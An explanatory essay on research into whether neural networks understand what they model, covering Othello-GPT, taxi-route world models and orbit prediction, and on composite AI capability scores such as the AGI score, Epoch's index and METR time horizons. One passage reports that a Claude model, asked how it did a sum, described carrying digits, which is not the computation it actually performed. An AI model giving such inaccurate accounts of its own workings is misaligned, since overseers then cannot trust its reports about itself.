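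The rule also differs from the one people use, which is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same dial-like method in a different type of network. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which other training settings produced quite different mechanisms. All of these networks could score 100% on the same test.

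It is even unclear what a network is supposed to understand. Power and colleagues point out that addition modulo 96 and multiplication of non-zero numbers modulo 97 produce the same table, apart from the names of the symbols. A network that has mastered this table has found its structure, but the data don't determine whether that structure is addition or multiplication. The octopus example raised the same problem, because a pattern of relations could fit more than one thing.

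### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game in which players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves such as E3 or F4. Its training data included neither the rules nor any depiction of the board.

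The researchers trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on roughly 110,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

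Linear probes misread the board more than 20% of the time. A nonlinear probe got the contents of a square wrong only 1.7% of the time, while the same kind of probe on a network with random weights was wrong about 25% of the time. The linear probes may have failed because the researchers trained them to tell whether each disc was black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) tested instead whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, and linear probes could then read the board well. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the network.

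In the more important part of the study, the researchers edited the model's activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. If its predictions had stayed the same, it would have averaged 2.68. The method also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors, so the model could not have taken its answers from a table of familiar positions.

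In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested the same basic idea on seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout. The Othello results are good evidence that a network trained only to predict sequences can represent what produced them.

### Good directions from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, reached a much less favourable conclusion from taxi routes. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and trained networks on routes written as a start, a destination and directions such as "north" or "east". Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from shortest routes altered to imitate traffic, and others from random ones.

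All the networks seemed to have learned the layout of the city. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of places were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from the networks' activations more than 90% of the time.

Choosing legal turns is weaker evidence of a map than it appears. In an example from the paper, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but more than 99% of its moves will be legal because columns fill up only near the end. To detect a map, a test has to evaluate moves beyond the next one.

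Vafa and colleagues used pairs of taxi routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination, so the same onward routes were possible after both. They sampled 30 continuations that the network allowed after one route and checked whether it also allowed them after the other. If it rejected even one, it failed on that pair. In a separate test, they replaced some of the network's turns with other legal ones to simulate detours, and checked whether it still reached the destination.

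They ran the same tests on both versions of Othello-GPT, pairing openings that led to the same board. The last three columns give the share of routes or games that were valid when random detours replaced 0%, 1% or 10% of the moves.

| Training data | Consistent pairs | No detours | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Taxi, routes with traffic | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
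| Taxi, random wandering | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The table resolves most of the apparent conflict between the Othello and taxi results. In both settings, the network trained on random moves did much better than those trained on purposeful ones. Expert players and efficient drivers use only a small part of what the rules allow, so a network can predict their moves well without representing the rest. The random datasets were also the largest, so the amount of data may matter too. Human text is also purposeful, which is a reason for caution about large language models.

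When the researchers drew the street map implied by the wandering network's routes, it contained flyovers and streets that pointed in impossible directions. Adding random mistakes to valid routes at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional slips alone don't explain the strange streets. But the same network still completed 97% of its routes when half of its turns were detours. An incoherent map can therefore support reliable navigation despite detours, at least when the training routes were varied enough.

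The consistency score is also very strict. The wandering network scores 100% if the test considers only the next turn and 50% if it considers complete continuations, but the lower score doesn't mean the network has learned half a map. People's mental maps can be impossible too. In 1983 Ian Moar and Gordon Bower asked residents of Cambridge, England, to estimate the angles between familiar streets, and their estimates for the three angles of a triangle added up to more than 180 degrees. Nobody has given the taxi test to taxi drivers, so we can use it to compare a network's map with a perfect map but not with a human one.

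Part of the networks' trouble came from their design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports substantial gains from using 48 thin layers instead of 12 wide ones, with about the same number of weights. It also avoided test routes that needed longer planning than the training routes. Researchers still use the taxi task, for example in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026).

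The consistency and detour tests use only a network's outputs, so they would also suit someone with an ability-based account. They measure a broader ability than giving directions, one that a coherent map would explain. In this case, supporters of either family of accounts would run nearly the same experiment.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network may use a representation for the task it learned but ignore it when learning a new task. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or about 20 billion tokens. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions of planets in new systems.

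Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, using the geometry of ellipses, but Isaac Newton found the law of force behind them. To test whether the network was more like Kepler or Newton, the researchers trained it a little further on small sets of examples and observed its answers for other cases. If its knowledge is organised around masses, positions and velocities, it should treat two systems alike when these quantities are similar. Across 100 such datasets, it often gave similar answers for very different systems and different answers for similar ones.

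The researchers then trained the network to output the force on a planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version of the experiment, they used a program to search for the equation that best fit the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different equations. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

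A program that has to fit a formula to erratic numbers will produce an odd formula, and a different one for each sample, so the five equations don't show that the network stores five laws. Also, a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the network arguably had no way to infer that mass from the orbit. The researchers partly allowed for this by supplying two true values for each system in the larger force test. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses and still didn't recover Newton's law.

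Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as any two words. Liu and colleagues probed the trained network and found only a blurred map of space, in which a circular orbit broke up into four clouds of points. A network can hardly compute a force that depends on distance without accurate distances.

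The researchers replaced the bins with ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Given a long stretch of the orbit, the network then fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. When they limited it to the most recent positions, they found representations of Newton's forces inside it. If Newton's laws give a deeper understanding than Kepler's, this small design change deepened the network's understanding. But the limit also built in some physics, because the researchers already knew that in Newton's theory the next position depends only on the present state, and they chose the limit accordingly.

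In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on 20 million games of Othello, then gave them small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. Transformers, the most common design, did no better on these tasks after Othello training than when they started from random weights. When another type of network was trained to output the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the board it produced still had the correct set of legal moves, so the network had recovered as much of the board as its original task required.

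Othello-GPT has an internal representation of the board and uses it to choose moves, but networks of this kind don't necessarily use such a representation when they learn something new. We would expect a person who understood the game to use their knowledge of the board, for instance when asked which colour has more discs.

### Tiers and fractures

Two recent proposals try to organise such findings. In the January 2026 version of their paper, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models. The first, conceptual understanding, comes from features, directions in the space of activations that connect the different appearances of one thing, such as a city's name in several languages. In the second, understanding the state of the world, the model connects features into facts and tracks changes. In the third, principled understanding,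 the model has a compact circuit that connects facts and no longer relies on memorising them. Othello-GPT's board fits the second tier, and the dials of modular addition fit the third.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that these findings make it hard to maintain that language models merely imitate patterns. They also say that the models differ from people in using many different mechanisms in parallel. Anthropic published an example from its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. When the model added 36 and 59, one path in the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit exactly. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the usual method of carrying the one, which is correct arithmetic but not what the network had done.

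Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defines understanding in a way meant to apply to both people and machines. Under this definition, a system understands a property of something if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, connects reliably to the thing, and supports good predictions. Understanding comes in degrees, but pure memorisation doesn't count, because a real regularity must allow a description shorter than a list of the data.

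Freeborn argues that neural networks often have such understanding but it is usually fractured. Their internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the subject. They don't explicitly derive what they know from more basic principles, and much of their competence is made up of pieces that each work only in a limited area. Many plain networks compute a patchwork of flat pieces. If such a network were trained on falls of up to three seconds, it could follow the curve of EQUATION closely with short straight segments, but beyond three seconds its last segment would continue in a straight line. At six seconds it might predict about 132 metres, when the correct answer is 176. This network falls between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, as most real networks probably do.

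Freeborn's standard is the ideal of scientific understanding, which most people also fail to meet. People catch balls without having explicit laws of motion in mind, and many know a subject only in disconnected pieces. A fractured understanding may therefore be quite close to an ordinary person's, even though it is far from an ideal physicist's. Freeborn also leaves language models for later work, because studying them would mean asking first whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them an understanding of the world.

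In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported that a language model has a shared workspace of verbalisable representations, which are internal states that the model can put into words and that more than one process can use. This bears on how fractured a model's understanding is. If what a model has learned about falling objects is in such a workspace, the model could use it to calculate, explain and correct mistakes, as we expect of a person who understands. However, the workspace could also contain wrong information, such as an impossible street map.

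### From one finding to a distance

Most of these findings are yes-or-no results about one target in one network. Some include numbers, such as a probe's error rate or the share of consistent pairs, but those depend on how powerful the probe is or how far ahead the test extends. The three tiers are ranked, but there is no unit for measuring the distance between them, and the same model could be on the third tier for addition and the first for chemistry.

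Research on modular addition comes closest to measuring a real distance. Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of the rule a half-trained network had learned because they knew the five frequencies the finished network used. They had to finish training the network first, and they had no general way to predict when a network would finish learning the rule. No one has a finished network that understands language or physics as humans do, and neuroscientists can't describe the human mechanism in nearly as much detail.

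Scale is the other difficulty. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyze a network with one layer and one task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warns that exact analysis is hard even for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because researchers don't always have a known formula to look for. In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

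The 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku traced computations through the whole model, but only one prompt at a time. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model did. They also used a simplified copy of the model, so they needed to check their explanations against the original. Most companies keep the weights of their most capable models private, so outside researchers can't probe those models.

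## Scores that put a number on the remaining gap

Researchers can test a model without seeing its weights, and several groups have combined the results of many tests into a single scale. Some of these scales use human performance as the end point, so a system's score appears to show how far it is from human ability. Others rank AI systems against one another or by the length of the tasks they can finish.

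### The AGI score

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the mental work people can do. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require it to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they score progress from 0% to 100%. They chose what to test by adapting the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century from correlations among people's results on many tests. The theory groups dozens of narrow abilities under a few broad ones, and most major intelligence tests now follow it.

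The AGI score covers ten broad abilities, each worth ten points. Most of them divide into narrower skills. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
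| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about pens | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
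| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks behind the score and suggest datasets for some of them, but they expect examiners to use the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed set of questions. This makes the score harder to inflate by training on the answers, but two examiners could reach different totals for the same system. The points are also coarse. GPT-4 could not attempt several of the speed tasks because it had no access to images or sound, while GPT-5 could attempt them but was slow, and both models got zero.

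A score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a university degree implies. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report giving the whole battery to a sample of people, so we don't know what an average adult would score. A blind person would lose all ten points for visual processing and some of those for working memory, but could understand English as well as anyone. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the score omits six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen broad human abilities, including smell, touch and the sense of movement.

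GPT-5's missing 43 points are spread across very different abilities. Ten are for long-term memory storage and seven for speed. At least sixteen are for images and sound, with six lost in visual processing, four in auditory processing and six in working memory, where GPT-5 scored perfectly on text. Another six are for memory retrieval, mostly because it made up facts. Only three are for reasoning and one for general knowledge.

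Weak vision may explain even some of the lost reasoning points. Khoja, one of the score's creators, and Hiscott report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of pictures. If this explanation is right, weak vision lowers a model's score under several headings, so weighting every ability equally counts that one fault several times.

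Some of these gaps have little to do with understanding. People with severe amnesia can't store new memories, but they still understand speech and know that dropped glass breaks. Others matter a great deal. GPT-5 got full marks for science, where a sample question asks for the net force on an object moving at a constant speed in a straight line. Yet according to Khoja and Hiscott, the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. A model could therefore do well on written physics questions and still fail to detect that a ball in a video is falling in an impossible way.

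A sample question can also test the easier part of an ability. For theory of mind, Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a shopper with mouldy crisps knows about the mould. A small model tested by Saxena and colleagues did far better on that kind of question than on predicting what someone would do. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that solving their examples isn't the same as mastering the task.

The score of 57% is also out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page, so GPT-6 Astra and other models released since GPT-5 have no official score. Newer models may have gained some of the missing points, because the reasoning tasks include ARC-style abstract puzzles, on which results have risen steeply.

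Critics also dispute what counts as part of the system being scored. Hendrycks and colleagues call long prompts and web search "capability contortions" when these make up for poor memory, because a strength in one area then hides a weakness in another. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that reasoning in writing before answering also uses a strength to cover for a weakness, yet GPT-5 was allowed to do it. The post also objects that a machine made of several parts that are intelligent only together could fail a test built around a single human-like mind.

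Whether the rule about tools is sensible depends on which system we mean. A model with frozen weights can't store new memories by itself, but it can with software that saves its notes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such workarounds are expensive and break down over weeks of work. Their claim is about today's tools, so better tools could make it false without any change to the model.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a broader criticism. Psychologists drew up the list of human abilities without AI in mind, so it is hard to adjust the list to reach a preferred conclusion. But whoever builds the score still has to choose how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight each ability and how to combine the results, and the theory's long record as an account of people does not support those choices.

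### One zero among ten

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine that is limited by its weakest parts, but they calculate the total by adding the ten scores, which lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. Suppose a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. There are at least three simple ways to combine the results:

- Arithmetic mean: (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90
- Geometric mean: (100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0
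- Minimum: 0

The formula determines whether the system scores close to human level or far below it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, using almost the same example of a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory storage. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts these formulas into one family, called the generalised mean:

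M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p sets how much a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, M is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p becomes more and more negative. Fourati used an earlier version of the AGI scores, which gave GPT-5 a total of 58. GPT-5's score falls to 50 when p is 0.5, to 16 at the geometric mean, and to about 0 when p is −0.5. Fourati proposes averaging M over p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7.

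GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would normally make its geometric mean zero rather than 16. Fourati's calculation replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and the published result matches a replacement of 0.0001%. A replacement of 1% would have given 39, and one a thousand times smaller than Fourati's would have given 8. No memory test could distinguish these replacement values, so this part of the result depends on a computational convenience.

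The same feature makes scores under the stricter formulas change sharply when a single ability improves. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its arithmetic mean would rise only from 58 to 61, while its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. The choice of formula therefore affects how much a given improvement counts, as well as how far the system appears to have come.

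Fourati supports the lower figure, 24%, by pointing out that it is closer than 58% to the ARC-AGI-2 scores of GPT-5 versions, which ranged from about 10% to 18%. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of generalised means have no common unit, so there was no reason to expect them to match. The best ARC-AGI-2 scores have also since passed 90%.

It would be better to choose a formula by finding out which abilities can substitute for which others, but that varies with what the system has to understand. Understanding a written contract requires reading and reasoning but not hearing, and musical skill can't make up for a lack of either reading or reasoning. A single formula for all ten abilities can't capture this variation, so the total is a poor guide to how well a system understands any particular thing.

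### Comparing a system with a sample of people

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a framework that would fill one gap in the AGI score by testing people as well as machines. They argue that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance and don't cover the full breadth of human cognition. Their framework lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). It adds problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the others.

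Examiners would give a system many private tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The result for each faculty is the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues look only at what a system achieves, not how, so the framework suits an ability-based account. They keep the ten results separate, so they don't need a formula for combining them, although someone still has to combine the tasks within each faculty.

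They also say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses", while one above the median on all ten matches at least half of the people in the sample. The second claim is true of each faculty separately but not of all ten together. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰) would be above the median on all ten. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share is larger, but it is still less than half unless the same people are above the median on every faculty. Most people would therefore have significant cognitive weaknesses by this standard, and a machine that failed it could still be about as capable as an ordinary person.

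Percentiles are easy to interpret, but they don't represent equal steps in ability. If ability follows a bell curve, moving from the 89th percentile to the 99th takes more than four times as much improvement as moving from the 50th to the 60th. Once a system outperforms everyone in the sample, its percentile can't rise any further, even if it improves.

The framework has not yet produced results for a real system. The three profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests are not good enough to produce real ones, with large gaps for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They were working with academic researchers on new private tests, which the framework needs before it can measure a system's distance from human ability.

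### Epoch's index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives each model one score based on many existing benchmarks. A plain average wouldn't work, because developers run different models on different tests, and a model that took only hard tests would look weak. Epoch instead estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. In simplified form, it assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

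where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a determines how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the recorded scores. To take invented numbers, suppose a is 0.2 and a test has a difficulty of 140. A model with a capability of 140 would then score 50% on it, and one at 150 would score 88%. On a harder test with a difficulty of 160, the model at 150 would score only 12%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided other models link their tests.

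In Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The estimates change slightly as new results arrive. In a later table, GPT-4 scores 126.2 (range about 121 to 130) and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5 (range about 159 to 166). These ranges don't overlap, so the newer model is clearly better at these tests.

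The numbers are partly a convention. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Setting them at 0 and 100 would have fitted the data equally well, and GPT-4 would then have scored −21 instead of 126, and Astra 185 instead of 167. Astra's score being a third higher than GPT-4's on Epoch's scale therefore does not mean that Astra is a third more capable.

The index also has no point for human-level ability. Epoch could in principle enter people's results as if they came from another model, but a single capability score would probably describe people badly. A typical person knows far fewer obscure facts than a language model but may be better at judging whether events in a video are possible. The formula would have to give that person one ability level and leave a lot of error unexplained.

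The index also depends on a supply of tests that models can't yet pass. When a test reaches saturation, meaning that the best systems get nearly everything right, it is little help in ranking them. Under the formula above, going from 97% to 98% implies about ten times the gain in capability of going from 50% to 51%. A single badly written question can therefore make a large difference to the estimated capability of a system that scores near the top.

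### The length of the tasks a model can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, uses time as its unit. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where the length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. METR estimates how long each one takes people, has the model attempt it, and fits a falling curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. A simple version of the curve is

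probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR could establish only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. No horizon for GPT-6 Astra appears to have been published.

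METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current task set has too few very long tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need enough tasks on both sides of that length, including long ones that the model often fails. When a model completes most of even the longest tasks, the 50% point depends on a handful of results or lies beyond the longest task, and small changes to the tasks or to the shape of the fitted curve can move it a long way.

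A model with a horizon of 12 hours fails half of all 12-hour tasks, so it can't be trusted with 12 hours of work. If b were 1, the same model would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. Developers who need reliable work would care more about these shorter times. There is also no number of hours at which a model would become human-level, because people can work on a project for years.

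Changing the tasks also changes the scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems' results on METR's current and previous task sets. If one system's horizon was ten times as long as another's on the old set, it was typically about sixteen times as long on the new one, so nobody can simply join old and new results into one line. Seven systems are too few for a precise estimate, and the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from about ten to twenty-five.

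### Zeros, units and what the tests measure

GPT-4's results show how little these scores have in common. It scores 27 out of 100 on the AGI score, about 126 on Epoch's index, and 3.5 minutes on METR's scale. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives it 58 out of 100 on a scale that combines 19 models' results on five benchmarks into the single measure that best captures the differences between the models. The weakest model in the sample gets 0 and the strongest, o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024, gets 100. Adding a stronger model to the sample would therefore lower GPT-4's score. The 58 and the 27 measure different distances, because 100 on the AGI score represents an imagined well-educated adult.

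To say that a system is halfway to human understanding, we would need a scale with a true zero, where zero means no understanding at all. METR's scale has a true zero, but it measures time rather than understanding. On the AGI score, zero means only that the system earned no points, and GPT-4 got zero for reasoning even though it could solve some reasoning problems. The rise from 27% to 57% shows progress on the listed tasks, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 has covered about half the distance to human understanding.

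We would also need equal units, which are hard to establish even between two related tests. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MMLU-Pro, a harder test with more answer options. He expressed the same results on three scales. In log odds, differences between systems were about the same size on both tests. In plain percentages, they were about 31% larger on MMLU-Pro, and on a logarithmic scale they were nearly twice as large.

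Scores are also hard to convert into a distance in compute. Of the 62 systems in Costa's sample, only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. All 35 openly available models have a compute estimate but no horizon, while most closed models in the sample, including all those from 2026, lack a compute estimate. The sample isn't a complete list, but it shows that most of the data needed for the conversion are missing.

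Better statistics would not ensure construct validity, meaning that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues, found that only about 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models, and that many benchmarks used vague or disputed definitions of the ability being tested. An average of such benchmarks can be very stable without measuring understanding.

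One way to check a test's validity is to remove the information needed to answer its questions and see whether a model still does better than guessing. Science News describes a 2021 study in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this to Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles meant to test common sense, by turning them into nonsense. Common sense shouldn't help with these versions, and guessing would score 50%. The language model RoBERTa still got at least 60% right, so part of its success on the original test must have come from something other than common sense. RoBERTa is old and weak by current standards, but few composite scores come with such a check for each of their parts.

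Tests designed for people rely on the fact that human abilities tend to go together. GPT-5 scored ten out of ten for mathematics and zero for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. The correlations that make the tests work for people evidently don't hold for this model, so examiners would need to establish separately what each test measures in a machine.

The 2026 results are similarly uneven. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated. The correction also mattered, because no system can fairly score 100% on a test with wrong answers in its key, and it dealt with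 errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

AI agents did less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering and produced a paper from each question. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

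Two papers are a very small sample, and neither model was Astra, so newer systems might do better. It would also help to know how often the original authors would have rejected papers by human researchers who started from the same questions. The contrast with FrontierMath is still informative, because a FrontierMath problem has a definite answer and someone else has already decided that it is worth solving. A researcher also has to choose which experiments to run, notice when a result is misleading and judge whether the work supports its conclusion. The agents did the engineering well, but that did not ensure they could do the rest.

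## Whether the distance can be estimated at all

Researchers could fix many of the faults in these scores by testing more people and writing better questions. But some critics think no test could show how far a machine is from human understanding. One reason they give is that progress so far may not lead to such understanding.

### A trend and a path

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that an early success is a step towards the final goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term against AI researchers who treated every improvement in their programs as progress along a continuum ending in AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had taken a step towards landing on the moon. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* gives later examples of systems described as such steps,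 including the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3.

At the top of a 30-metre tree, the monkey is closer to the moon, though by less than a ten-millionth of the way. So a distance can be real and correctly measured even though the method that shortened it stops working at the treetop. The monkey's height may also have risen steadily until then, so a smooth curve of progress does not refute the argument.

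Success across many different tasks is better evidence of progress than success at one. A trick that works for chess shouldn't also help with contracts, proofs and unfamiliar games, so a method that improves results on many such tasks has probably captured something they share. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people mostly learned that a computer can play chess without techniques that generalise easily. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, was better evidence of progress because it applied fairly general techniques to one game. Today's models are more general still, since a single network can write code, solve research problems in mathematics and learn new games.

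However, breadth across benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers train models on tasks that a computer can check, and benchmark makers prefer the same kind of task. On work that nobody can grade automatically, models should improve at a similar rate if the trend is a path, but fall further behind if it is a tree.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that models' performance on real work is falling behind estimates based on benchmarks. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks their own staff gave to AI. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also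 found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted.

Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR bases its task lengths on a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the field may be up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold correction would reduce the factor of 33 to about three. It would not explain why the gap widened, although staff may have handed over harder work as the models improved. The length of task that OpenAI's models could handle was still increasing, so Naam's data look more like slower progress than a limit. They are a good reason not to estimate the distance from a benchmark trend, but a weaker reason to think there is no path to human-like understanding.

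It would be just as hasty to conclude from past disappointments that no path exists. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very negative report on AI for the British government. A letter about it in The New York Review of Books objected that he had mostly inferred future failure from past failure. Lighthill blamed the past failures on the huge number of combinations that programs had to search. The letter pointed out that better programs might soon learn to search far fewer.

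### Parts that nobody has listed

A path may also have more stages than anyone knows about. Yudkowsky argues that to know AGI is decades away, we would need to know which pieces are missing and how hard each one is to obtain. We are unlikely to know that until we have all the pieces, and after the next breakthrough we still won't know how many more are needed. The same reasoning applies to the claim that AGI is close because only one or two pieces are missing.

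In the 1980s, companies built "expert systems" by asking specialists to write down the rules they followed. According to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the systems failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on common sense, which they used without noticing and so left out of the rules.

Even so, a list of known failures is useful if someone writes it down and checks it later. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports such a list, given by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, in April 2026. He said models still lacked continual learning, reliable memory and consistent reasoning. Anyone can test for these in a year, and GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories was an early result for one of them.

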